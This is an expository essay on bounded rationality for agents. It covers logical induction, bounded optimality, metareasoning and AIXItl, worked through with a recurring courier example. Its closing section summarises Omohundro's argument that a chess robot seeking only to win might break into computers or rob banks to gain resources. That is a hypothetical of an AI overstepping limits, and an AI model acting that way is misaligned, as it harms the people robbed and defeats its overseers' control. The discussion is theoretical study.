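Even an agent that only needs to pick the right action may be unable to do so efficiently. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers a decision-maker who knows how a signal was produced but has no table showing how likely each signal is in each state of the world. An investor reading a company's accounts might be in this position. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no polynomial-time procedure can always choose the best action unless one action is best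 in every state. This holds even if only two signals are possible.

Settling for a nearly optimal action helps little. Suppose the courier earns 10 for taking road A if it is clear, 2 if it is flooded, and 6 for taking road B either way. Always taking road B guarantees at least 60 per cent of the best expected pay, whatever the evidence. Liu's theorem implies that, if P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic procedure can guarantee even slightly more than 60 per cent after every signal from every possible source.

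The task is easier if the number of possible signals is limited and the courier only needs to do well on average, with high probability. The courier can then simulate the gauge many times on a flooded road and many times on a clear one, and use the counts to estimate the probabilities. The number of simulations needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible signals. A very rare signal may never appear in the simulations, but because it is rare, it contributes little to the average.

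### Logical omniscience

In all these cases, the agent has the information that determines the answer but hasn't worked it out. Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of ignorance, because it assumes that the agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, a property called logical omniscience.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between empirical and logical uncertainty with a computer whose program we know. We have empirical uncertainty about its output if the input came from a coin toss we didn't see, and only looking at the coin will resolve it. We have logical uncertainty if the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we haven't done the calculation. We can reduce this uncertainty by thinking, without any new observation.

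A perfect Bayesian can't give a probability of 0.1 to the claim that this digit is a 7, even though that seems reasonable. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does. Under the laws of probability, an agent can't be less sure of a consequence than of the facts that imply it, so it must give the claim a probability of 1. If the claim is false, the same reasoning gives it a probability of 0.

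A bounded agent that answers 0.1 therefore breaks the laws of probability. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes more generally that we can't expect estimates made with bounded computation to obey these laws, because obeying them itself takes computation. The agent then loses some of the usual guarantees, such as immunity to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. If the agent takes bets on the digit at odds of 0.1, anyone who has calculated the digit can win its money without risk.

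Learning from evidence also becomes harder, because applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how strongly each hypothesis predicted what the agent saw. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein developed general relativity, yet the theory gained credibility when it turned out to explain the anomaly. An omniscient Bayesian would have had the theory among its hypotheses from the start and raised its probability as soon as the observations came in.

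Giving the agent a prior over mathematical claims and having it update on each theorem it proves doesn't repair the theory. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains why. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. A computable prior therefore contains no fully correct hypothesis, and as the agent proves more theorems, its beliefs can swing wildly instead of settling down.

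Yudkowsky gives an example on Arbital of how a bounded agent can look incoherent while reasoning sensibly. Let A be a theorem the agent hasn't proved and B a lemma that would help prove it. The agent might give A a probability of 0.4 when asked about A alone. If it is then asked how likely A and B are to both be true, it notices how useful B is and says 0.6. But A and B can't both be true unless A is true, so the second probability should never exceed the first.

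This resembles the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a combination more likely than one of its parts, but the agent never holds both estimates at the same time. After thinking about B, it would presumably raise its estimate for A too. Still, someone could profit from the change by paying the agent 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is true, then charging it 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A and B are both true. The first ticket always pays at least as much as the second, so they gain at least 20 cents.

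Any agent that changes its mind can lose money this way to someone with lucky timing. The problem is more serious if the changes are predictable, because anyone who knows that mentioning a lemma will raise the price can repeat the trick forever. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that some bounded form of Bayesian rationality would fit advanced agents, but said that the details were largely missing.

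### Logical induction

Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI try to fill part of that gap by treating the agent's probabilities as prices. Each sentence in a formal language, such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. An agent that gives a sentence a probability of 0.1 has to buy or sell the corresponding share for 10 cents. The agent publishes a new list of prices each day.

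Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves theorems and adds them to a list. It might be a program that searches all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. The agent has to assign probabilities to sentences well before this process proves or disproves them.

A collection of traders can buy and sell at the agent's prices. Each trader is a rule that places orders based on all the prices up to the present day. The traders that matter are efficiently computable, which means that the time they take to compute their strategy for day n can grow with n, but at most polynomially.

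A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues measure these gains and losses by valuing the trader's shares each day under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with basic logic and the theorems proved so far. Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader has never had more than $50 at risk. Each share it buys after that earns a guaranteed 50 cents, so its total profit grows without limit.

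The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. An agent whose prices meet it is called a logical inductor. The criterion is weaker than the older requirement that an agent be immune to every Dutch book, because it rules out only unlimited losses to betting strategies that a computer can compute efficiently.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet the criterion. If a trader's orders change continuously with the prices, there are prices at which it would make no trades. Requiring continuity also avoids some paradoxes of self-reference. The algorithm combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and uses the combined trader's orders to set prices that none of them can exploit.

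Among other things, the criterion implies that the price of every sentence settles down in the long run. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains why with a simple trader. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, the trader could buy at the bottom and sell at the top, making 20 cents each time. No trader can keep doing this forever against a logical inductor, so the swings must die out. Similar arguments show that the final prices obey the laws of probability and that the final price of a sentence the theory can neither prove nor disprove is never exactly 0 or 1. The final prices also match Solomonoff's predictor, up to a constant factor.

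A logical inductor can learn patterns before it can prove the individual cases, which is important for a bounded agent. If a program only ever produces outputs in a certain range, the inductor learns to expect this without running the program on each new input. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of π, it learns to assign "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 0.1 for large n. And if mentioning helpful lemmas raised its probabilities in a way that an efficient trader could exploit without limit, the inductor would eventually have to correct the pattern.

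"Eventually" could be a very long time, because the criterion forbids only unlimited profit, and traders can make only a finite profit from a finite run of bad prices. Replacing a logical inductor's prices on the first million days with nonsense would leave it a logical inductor. The known bounds on how fast its beliefs improve are poor, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". The algorithm also uses its resources inefficiently and has no way to prioritize questions. *ARCHES* adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a given task needs.

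### Bounded inductive rationality

A logical inductor gives probabilities, but an agent also has to act on them. Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π. Bayesian decision theory recommends calculating the digit, which is probably impossible in practice. If the agent can't predict the digit better than chance, it should surely take the 0.6. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, try to justify that answer without assuming logical omniscience.

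The agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each one, it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sees the reward it gets. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The list might contain every hypothesis that a computer can evaluate within a certain time limit.

The theory imposes two conditions on the agent. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, it must have good grounds for rejecting any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. To get those grounds, it has to follow the hypothesis's advice repeatedly and find that the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards keeps growing.

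Suppose an agent chooses in every round between a bet on a new, distant digit of π and a sure reward of 0.6. One hypothesis always recommends the sure reward and predicts exactly 0.6. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimates must be at least 0.6, and because it can't keep overestimating, its average reward must reach 0.6 too. Betting on the digits yields only 0.5 on average, so in the long run the agent has to take the sure reward in almost every round.

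If the sure payment were 0.4, the decisive hypothesis would be one that recommends betting on the digit and promises 0.49. The agent's tests would earn more than that, about 0.5 on average, so the agent would have no grounds to reject the hypothesis. Hypotheses that promise amounts ever closer to 0.5, such as 0.499, would raise the agent's average earnings towards 0.5, and it would learn to bet on the digits.

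Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and receives the reward. If a hypothesis promises 0.9 from a bet on a digit of π that returns 0.5 on average, it loses an average of 0.4 each time it wins the auction, so it soon runs out of wealth. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. The total allowance paid per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's share adds up without limit, so even a discredited hypothesis can eventually afford another test.

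The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. But except in trivial cases, an agent that meets the conditions for every hypothesis computable within a given time limit can't itself run within that limit.

The theory's guarantees have the same weakness as those of logical induction, which is that the agent may play the π game badly for a very long time before it learns. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell an agent how best to use, say, ten hours on a particular computer for any problem whatever.

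Repeated testing is also harder to accept outside a casino. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for driving into deep water, the courier has to try it, perhaps many times. The theory's objective is only the reward in the current round, so it doesn't account for how losing the van would affect later deliveries.

### A world larger than the agent

A bounded agent's hypotheses may also all be wrong. Bayesian theorems often assume realizability, which means that the agent gives some probability to the true environment. An agent inside a larger world can't store every detail of that world, since the details include the agent itself. It might still know a short, exact description of the world, such as the laws of physics and how the universe began, but it could work out only a tiny part of what that description implies.

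Bayes' rule keeps some of its value without realizability. The total loss from an agent's predictions can exceed that of any one of its hypotheses by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the hypothesis's prior. Loss is commonly measured in bits, with a prediction that gave a probability of 1/2 to what happened adding one bit. On this scale, the agent's total loss can exceed that of a hypothesis with a prior of 1/1,024 by at most 10 bits, over any number of predictions. But this guarantees little if all the hypotheses predict poorly. MIRI lists what can go wrong, including arbitrarily bad estimates of averages and beliefs that never settle.

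Suppose the courier considers only two theories about road A, that it floods on 40 per cent of days and that it floods on 60 per cent. The road actually floods on half of all days, independently from day to day. Each flooded day multiplies the odds in favour of the second theory by 1.5, and each dry day divides them by 1.5. Once flooded days outnumber dry ones by 20, the courier favours the second theory by more than 3,000 to 1. But the difference between the two counts drifts at random, and sooner or later dry days will be 20 ahead. The courier will then be just as confident in the first theory, and will keep switching between the two forever.

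Limited memory can also make it worthwhile never to stop learning. If road A floods every day for half the year and stays dry for the other half, a courier with a calendar can learn the pattern once and then stop. A courier who can remember only one number will predict badly if that number stays fixed at the long-run average of 0.5. Resetting it each day to the previous day's outcome (1 for flooded, 0 for dry) works much better, because the prediction is then wrong only twice a year.

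In continual learning, the study of systems that keep adapting, the big world hypothesis holds that the world is bigger than the agent. The agent may therefore lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution and should keep adjusting an approximate one. Earlier work usually limited the agent's memory or computation artificially. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead derive the limit from the fact that the agent is part of its environment.

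The environment can simulate any computer program, and each small part of it changes according to the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a machine with a finite number of internal states that occupies a finite region of such an environment. However large the agent is, there are patterns of behaviour it can't produce, while the environment around it has no such limit.

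Lewandowski and colleagues then give the agent an unusual goal, which they call interactivity. It rests on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. An agent's interactivity is

complexity of its future behaviour − complexity of that behaviour given its past.

Behaviour here includes both what the agent observes and what it does. An agent that repeats one action forever scores low because its future is simple. One that acts at random also scores low, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but becomes predictable from experience. The highest possible score always rises with the agent's capacity.

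Algorithmic complexity is uncomputable in general, so a practical agent has to use a substitute. Lewandowski and colleagues take two copies of the agent's own predictor, one frozen at the present moment and one that keeps learning, and compare their errors in predicting the agent's future behaviour. The agent's score is the frozen copy's total error minus the learning copy's. They prove that an agent pursuing this score is limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could have.

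The second result is nearly true by definition. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. If the agent stops changing how it acts, the predictor can eventually learn to predict its behaviour, and the gap shrinks. The theorem therefore doesn't cover agents with ordinary goals, such as the courier with the calendar, who lost nothing by stopping. The one-number courier shows that an agent with an ordinary goal can also need to keep learning, but only because its memory is too small for the pattern it faces.

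The experiments are also far from a big world in the everyday sense. The agent observes only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers, and tries to keep its interactivity high. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network for choosing these actions. Deep linear networks, which only add and rescale their inputs layer by layer, sustained their interactivity and reached higher levels with more layers. In networks with ReLU units, a common component that turns negative values into zero, interactivity collapsed. Lewandowski and colleagues tested networks of at most four layers, and they say that instability in their training method may explain part of the difference.

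## Choosing well with limited time and computation

So far, the courier's calculations have taken no time. In reality, a courier who spends five minutes calculating probabilities delivers the parcel five minutes later. A bounded agent therefore has to choose how long to think and which options to consider, as well as what to do.

### Taking the first option that is good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people facing complicated choices compute expected utilities. He suggested a simpler procedure in which the agent sets an aspiration level, which divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. It then looks at its options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. Simon soon named this "satisficing". A courier who is content with any average travel time under an hour takes road A or road B, whichever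 comes to mind first, without examining the other routes.

Looking for a good enough option instead of the best one can greatly reduce the computation needed. Simon estimated that the next eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game can be played in about 10^24 ways. When he looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of the two positions he tried.

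Dividing offers into "good enough" and "not good enough" seems to waste information, since someone who would accept $15,000 for a house still prefers $25,000 to $16,000. Simon replies that offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The aspiration level is then the lowest price the seller will accept. Simon proved that the best such price equals the amount the seller can expect to get, on average, by refusing today's offer and choosing well from then on.

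Suppose a seller receives one offer a day, equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, and must accept whatever comes on the last day. With two days left, the seller should refuse $10,000, because the last day's offer will be $15,000 on average. Following this rule yields about $16,667 on average, so with three days left the seller should refuse $15,000 as well.

This calculation requires the probability of every offer on every remaining day, which real sellers don't know. Simon's seller starts with a high price, watches the offers and raises or lowers the price until an offer meets it. An agent that keeps failing to find a satisfactory option can widen its search instead of lowering its standards.

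Such adjustments take little computation, but they are not guaranteed to end at a good level. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian accept that satisficing describes many real decision-makers, but they find that it offers no general method for designing a bounded agent.

### What a calculation is worth

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that an agent should maximise expected utility while taking into account the time and computation that deliberation uses. This requires metareasoning, which means deciding which computations to perform and when to stop and act. The computer scientist Doyle likewise treats deciding how to think as an economic problem, because thinking takes effort and may not succeed.

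Suppose the courier hasn't read the gauge beside road A but has rainfall and river records in the van. A long calculation on those records would give the courier exactly as much information as the gauge. An unbounded agent with the same records would already know the answer, but the courier has logical uncertainty about it and can remove that uncertainty only by taking the time to calculate.

As with the gauge, acting on the result cuts the average drive from 48 minutes to about 41.2. The value of a computation is

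expected utility of acting after it − expected utility of acting now − cost of the time it takes.

If utility is measured in minutes saved, the value of the calculation is 6.8 minus the number of minutes it takes. The courier should therefore do a 3-minute calculation, which is worth 3.8 minutes, but skip a 10-minute one, which is worth −3.2 minutes.

All of the 6.8 minutes saved come from cases in which the calculation changes the courier's choice. It predicts a flood 38 per cent of the time, and switching to road B then saves about 18 minutes. If road B took 70 minutes instead of 50, the courier would stay on road A even after a flood prediction, since road A would average 68 minutes. The calculation would then save no time, even though its predictions would be just as accurate.

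The value of the calculation also depends on the utility function. If the parcel only has to arrive within the hour, road B is certain to be fast enough, so the calculation can't help. If it takes more than 10 minutes, it does harm, because road B is then too slow as well. If the river is rising, even a short calculation has a drawback beyond the delay, because road A gets worse in the meantime.

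Programs can do a simple kind of metareasoning with an anytime algorithm, which produces an answer early and improves it for as long as it runs. Many chess programs search one move ahead, then two, then three, and play the best move found when time runs out. In 1989 Russell and Eric Wefald went further with a method that does part of the metareasoning in advance, so a program can quickly estimate how one more computation would affect its choice.

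These methods are approximations and can go wrong. Suppose the first half of the courier's 3-minute calculation gives nothing to act on by itself. A courier who evaluates one step at a time will see no benefit in spending 1.5 minutes on it, and so will leave at once and lose the 3.8 minutes that the whole calculation would have saved.

### Deciding how long to decide

Working out that the calculation saves 6.8 minutes also takes time. If the courier spends 4 minutes on that estimate and 3 on the calculation itself, the total of 7 minutes exceeds the saving, and the courier would have done better to skip both. Deciding whether to make the estimate takes time too, as does deciding whether to consider that question, so an agent that had to justify every computation with another one would never start.

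Bounded optimality avoids the regress by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. Suppose the courier's records are tidy on half of all days, when the calculation takes 3 minutes, and messy on the other half, when it takes 10. The courier company can compare a few standing rules by their average times, with all thinking included:

| Program | Tidy days | Messy days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
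| Leave at once | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Always calculate | 44.2 | 51.2 | 47.7 |
| Spend 1 minute checking the records, then calculate only if they are tidy | 45.2 | 49 | 47.1 |
| The same, with a check that takes 2 minutes | 46.2 | 50 | 48.1 |

Metareasoning is worthwhile if the check takes one minute. If it takes two, the courier does better to calculate every day without checking first, even though this wastes time on messy days. The courier never has to decide whether to check, because the program either includes the check or leaves it out, and the program's score includes the time the check takes. The company compares the programs only once, and this doesn't delay any deliveries.

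### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian distinguish four things that "rational" could mean for a machine. The courier's numbers show how far apart they are.

- A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every moment, given the information it has received, and needs no time to find it. Such a courier averages 41.2 minutes.
- A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that was best when it began to think. This courier always finishes the calculation and averages 47.7 minutes. In harder problems the delay can be absurd: Russell and Subramanian mention a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10^50 times too long.
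- An agent with metalevel rationality performs the best possible computations for each decision and then acts. It would calculate on tidy days and leave at once on messy ones, without spending a second to find out which kind of day it was. Its average is 46.1 minutes.
- A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program available for its machine. Among the rules in the table, with a one-minute check, that program averages 47.1 minutes.

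No courier in this example can reach 41.2 or 46.1 minutes, because perfect rationality assumes that calculating takes no time, and metalevel rationality assumes that choosing what to calculate takes no time. A real courier can meet the slower standard of 47.1 minutes.

Russell and Subramanian define the bounded-optimal program as

l* = argmax(l in L_M) V(l, M, E).

M is the machine, and L_M is the set of all programs it can run. E is a set of environments, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the average utility of the outcomes when M runs program l in those environments. A slow program gets a low score because the environment changes while it computes. The best program, l*, exists if M's memory is finite, since M can then run only finitely many programs.

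A personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold about 2^67,000,000 different programs. Only a tiny fraction play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian don't identify it, but it can't be a program that searches every game to the end, because that program would lose on time.

The utility function in V is part of the designer's problem and need not appear anywhere in the agent. A bounded-optimal program might store probabilities and utilities, or it might be a set of reflexes that happen to suit its tasks. The definition therefore doesn't require the beliefs and preferences on Yudkowsky's list. A bounded-optimal agent has them only if their benefit justifies the computation they use on that machine.

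Limits on programs can also change which behaviour is rational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If unbounded players know how many rounds there will be, they defect in the last round, so they also defect in the one before, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that largely cooperative play can be stable if both players are simple machines with limited memory. The machines' number of internal states only has to stay below an exponential function of the number of rounds.

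### A machine that sorts letters

Russell and Subramanian construct agents that are provably bounded optimal, to show that the definition can be met. Their example is a machine that reads the postcode on a letter and sends the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. The machine has several reading procedures with known running times and accuracies. Its program runs some of them in a fixed order, and when time is up it uses the answer from the most accurate one that has finished.

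If the next letter always arrives at a known moment, the best program is the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If every second of running time carries the same penalty instead, the best program is the procedure with the highest accuracy after subtracting its total time penalty. The courier who chose between leaving at once and calculating faced this second kind of problem.

An uncertain deadline makes a sequence useful. Suppose a quick reader takes 1 second and is right 60 per cent of the time, while a careful reader takes 4 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and a letter with no finished reading scores nothing. Either reader alone scores 0.54. Running the quick one and then the careful one gives

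0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.69,

because the machine has only the quick answer between the first and fifth seconds and the careful answer after that. But if the next letter always came after exactly 4 seconds, the quick reader would merely get in the way. The careful reader alone would score 0.9 and the sequence 0.6.

Russell and Subramanian give an efficient method for finding the best sequence. They tested it in a simulation with 40 neural networks of different speeds, assuming that accuracy rose with running time along a smooth curve. At the best setting, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network, with no extra computing power. This advantage grew as the arrival times became more irregular.

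These proofs cover a narrow class of agents. The sequence is the best arrangement of the given procedures, not the best program the machine could run. Also, each letter doesn't affect the next.

### Getting close on a slightly faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile because a small change to the machine can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, when its machine is sped up by some constant factor, its worst-case performance in every sufficiently complex environment is at least as good as that of any other program on the original machine. The same factor must work however complex the environment becomes. Computer scientists allow the same kind of slack when they compare how quickly algorithms' running times grow and ignore constant factors.

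With this slack, one program can cope with any deadline. Suppose we have a good program for each deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. We run them in order and keep the best answer so far. If the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds, the program designed for 8 is at least as good as the one we needed. Running the series through that program takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or less than 4 on a machine four times as fast. The same reasoning works for every deadline. The first number in the series that reaches the deadline is less than twice the deadline, and the numbers up to and including it add up to less than twice that number, so the total is less than four times the deadline. If each program in the series is the best for its own deadline on the original machine, a fourfold speed-up is therefore enough to do at least as well as the best program for any deadline.

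The combined program still needs a way to determine when to stop. If there is a deadline, a signal that it has arrived is enough. If delay instead makes acting less valuable, Russell and Subramanian give the program an aspiration level, as Simon did, and it acts as soon as an answer reaches that level. Their theorem assumes that a suitable level and the programs for the individual deadlines are given. The construction proves that an agent can do without advance knowledge of its deadline if its machine is faster by a small constant factor.

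### AIXItl and smaller versions of AIXI

Hutter's AIXItl also explicitly limits the length of the candidate programs, l, and the computation time each may use per cycle, t (Sunehag, 2026, *From Grind to Grasp*). Each candidate is a possible policy that must also predict how much reward it will earn. AIXItl keeps the candidates that come with a proof that they never overestimate this reward. In each cycle, it runs them all and follows the one that predicts the most reward.

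AIXItl does at least as well as any candidate that passes the test, but running all the candidates takes about t × 2^l steps per cycle. A length limit of 100 bits, enough for about a dozen characters of text, allows about 10^30 programs. A computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run one step of each. Asymptotic bounded optimality allows an agent a computer that is faster than its rivals' by a fixed factor, but AIXItl needs a factor that doubles with each bit added to the length limit. AIXItl is therefore computable within finite limits but far from bounded-optimal.

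Practical approximations depart much further from AIXI. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built an agent that predicts using only a restricted family of models based on recent history, and plans by sampling possible futures instead of examining them all. It learned small games, including noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man. Such an agent can run on an ordinary computer because its designers chose a small set of hypotheses and a search method, but AIXI's definition doesn't show that they chose the best ones for that computer.

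### Other ways to charge for thinking

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed an information-theoretic account of bounded rationality. The agent starts with default probabilities for its actions and pays for moving away from them. It maximises

expected utility − (1/β) × information cost,

where the information cost measures how far its final probabilities differ from the defaults, and β says how cheap information is. The solution is to choose each action with a probability proportional to its default probability times e^(β × utility). Suppose the courier's default is to toss a coin between road A, at −48, and road B, at −50. If β is 0, the courier just tosses the coin. If β is 0.5, road A has a probability of about 73 per cent, and with a very large β the courier almost always takes road A.

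This gives a simple formula for imperfect choice, but its penalty measures information rather than computation time. Moving from a coin toss to a firm choice between two roads adds a penalty of one bit, whether finding the better road takes 3 minutes or a year. The account suits agents whose main limit is how much information they can take in or store, but it doesn't determine when the courier should stop calculating.

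Psychologists use an idea related to bounded optimality to explain human behaviour. An essay published by Edge suggests that some apparent errors come from comparing people with the wrong standard. Perfect reasoning about whether to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is useless if it takes more than a few seconds. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths call their version resource rationality, and Lieder (2020) defines it relative to the heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that a particular brain can run. The researcher works out which of those shortcuts would serve the person best, taking mental effort into account, then compares the answer with what people do. The account needs good evidence about that effort, because a poor assumption about it could make almost any mistake look sensible.

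Sunehag, a researcher at Google DeepMind, studies agents with a limited budget for work, which he measures by counting computation. Reading observations, updating beliefs and choosing what to compute all use up the budget. He objects that AIXI leaves out the benefit of doing a computation once and reusing the result, since an agent with unlimited computation gains nothing by saving its results. For a bounded agent, that benefit can determine which computations are worthwhile. Suppose the courier's calculation always takes 10 minutes, which is too long to be worthwhile, but a table that takes two hours to prepare would cut it to 3 minutes. Each later trip would then save 3.8 minutes compared with leaving at once. That is too little to justify making the table for any single trip, but over 32 trips it adds up to more than the two hours of preparation.

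Sunehag also measures how information can replace work. A program that finds a 20-digit binary code by testing every possibility in order needs about a million tests if the correct one comes last. A hint that gives the first 10 digits cuts this to 1,024, and each further digit halves it. For a given budget, he measures a task's difficulty by the length of the shortest hint that lets the agent succeed.

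### Which machine, which tasks and who finds the program?

Bounded optimality is relative to a machine and a set of tasks. The best rule for a courier whose road floods on 30 per cent of days may be bad in a town with a different flood rate. The designer has to specify how likely each environment is, so the problem of choosing a prior, a serious one for AIXI, passes from the agent to its designer. A program can also have the best average performance and still fail badly in an environment that the designer thought unlikely.

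Defenders can accept most of this, since a real agent's merits do depend on its machine and the tasks it meets. As Sunehag notes, one chess engine may play better with little computation while another gains more from a larger budget, so the question of which is better may have no answer unless a budget is given. Asymptotic bounded optimality also removes some of the dependence on the machine. In an update of a 1997 paper, Russell still prefers bounded optimality to the alternatives, because he thinks it is closer to what people informally mean by intelligence and narrows the gap between theory and practice.

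A more serious problem is that the definition of bounded optimality seldom helps anyone find the best program. By this definition, one of 2^67,000,000 chess programs is best, but knowing that doesn't help a programmer write it. Russell and Subramanian admit that they exhibit only very simple agents and that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve in larger classes of programs. They expect the best designs to be rather arcane and learning to play a large part in finding them.

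They prove one result about learning. If a learning method produces procedures that are each within some margin of the best for their running time, and estimates their accuracy well, then with high probability the sequence built from them falls short of the optimal one by at most that margin plus twice the error in the estimates. The search for a program can use far more time and hardware than the program itself, as when the courier company compared its rules in advance.

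The designer also has limited time and computation. Sunehag describes a search that tests every routine up to a certain length on a set of training tasks and keeps the one that needs the least total work. The search always finishes because each routine shares its running time with a slow method that is sure to find an answer. But the number of routines doubles with each extra bit of length, and the chosen routine may save no work on tasks outside the training set. In practice, a designer can hope for a program that beats the known alternatives on the tasks tried so far, though this would not prove that no better program exists.

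In the mail sorter, learning happens before the program starts work. But Russell and Subramanian point out that an agent that learns while it works may have no program that stays best if, as in the big world hypothesis, the agent is too small to handle everything it meets.

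## Allocating resources, getting around obstacles and responding to incentives

A bounded agent has to ration other resources besides time to think. The courier also has a limited working day and one tank of fuel, shares the roads with rivals, and works under rules that other people wrote. The economic properties on Yudkowsky's list describe how a standard agent handles such conditions.

### Dividing limited means

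Suppose the courier works six hours a day and splits them between two districts. In each district the courier starts with the densest streets, so every extra hour there brings fewer deliveries:

| Deliveries in the | 1st hour | 2nd hour | 3rd hour | 4th hour | 5th hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| South | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three hours in each district give 28 deliveries. The last hour in the north yields 4 and the last hour in the south only 1, so the courier should move an hour north. This loses 1 delivery and gains 3, since the fourth northern hour yields one less than the third. The total is now 30, and the last hour in each district yields 3. Moving another hour in either direction would lose 3 deliveries and gain 1, so the courier should stop there.

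An allocation is efficient when the agent can't raise expected utility by moving resources from one use to another. A little more of a resource should then add the same expected utility wherever the agent puts it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, calls this the resource balance principle. He also applies it to storage, hardware and computation, so rationing thought is a special case.

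Checking one hour at a time works only if each extra hour brings less than the one before. Suppose there is a third district an hour's drive away, where the first hour yields nothing and the second yields 8 deliveries. Moving one hour of work there loses 3 deliveries, but moving two loses 6 and gains 8. A bounded agent can easily miss this. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent instrumentally efficient relative to you if you can't think of a strategy that would serve its goals better. A colleague who knew about the third district could improve on the courier's plan, so the courier isn't efficient relative to that colleague.

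Efficient allocations also imply prices. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the example of a hospital administrator who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves 3 lives, a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves 1, and hygiene training for nurses costs $10,000 and saves 100. An administrator who pays for the transplant and skips the other two could instead have saved 103 lives for $110,000. Once no such swap remains, an outsider can describe the choices with a single price, such as $500,000 per life. The administrator funds whatever costs less per life and refuses whatever costs more, but doesn't need to care about money or think of that figure.

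The description is less accurate when the options are large. With $4 million left, the administrator can't buy a programme that saves 15 lives for $5 million, and may have to fund one that saves 8 for $4 million instead.

### Why this needs no separate drive

The courier moved an hour north because that led to more deliveries, and an instinct for saving time would have made no difference. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's later article describes them as instrumental subgoals, which an agent adopts because they help with some other goal. A chess robot that values only winning would benefit from more computing power and money for chess tutors, so it might break into computers or rob banks.

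An agent that saves a resource by instinct behaves differently from one that saves it as a subgoal once saving it no longer helps. If the company will drain the van's tank at midnight, a courier with an instinct for thrift will still save fuel all evening, while one who chooses by consequences will burn it by taking the longer, faster motorway. Omohundro's argument is about most goals, and even for the chess robot it implies bank robbery only if the robot expects to get away with it.

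The robot also has to see the connection between banks and chess. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes a chain in the opposite direction, in which a chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, and the prize money pays for a rental car to fetch milk. An ordinary chess program plans far ahead within a game but can't plan for anything outside it.

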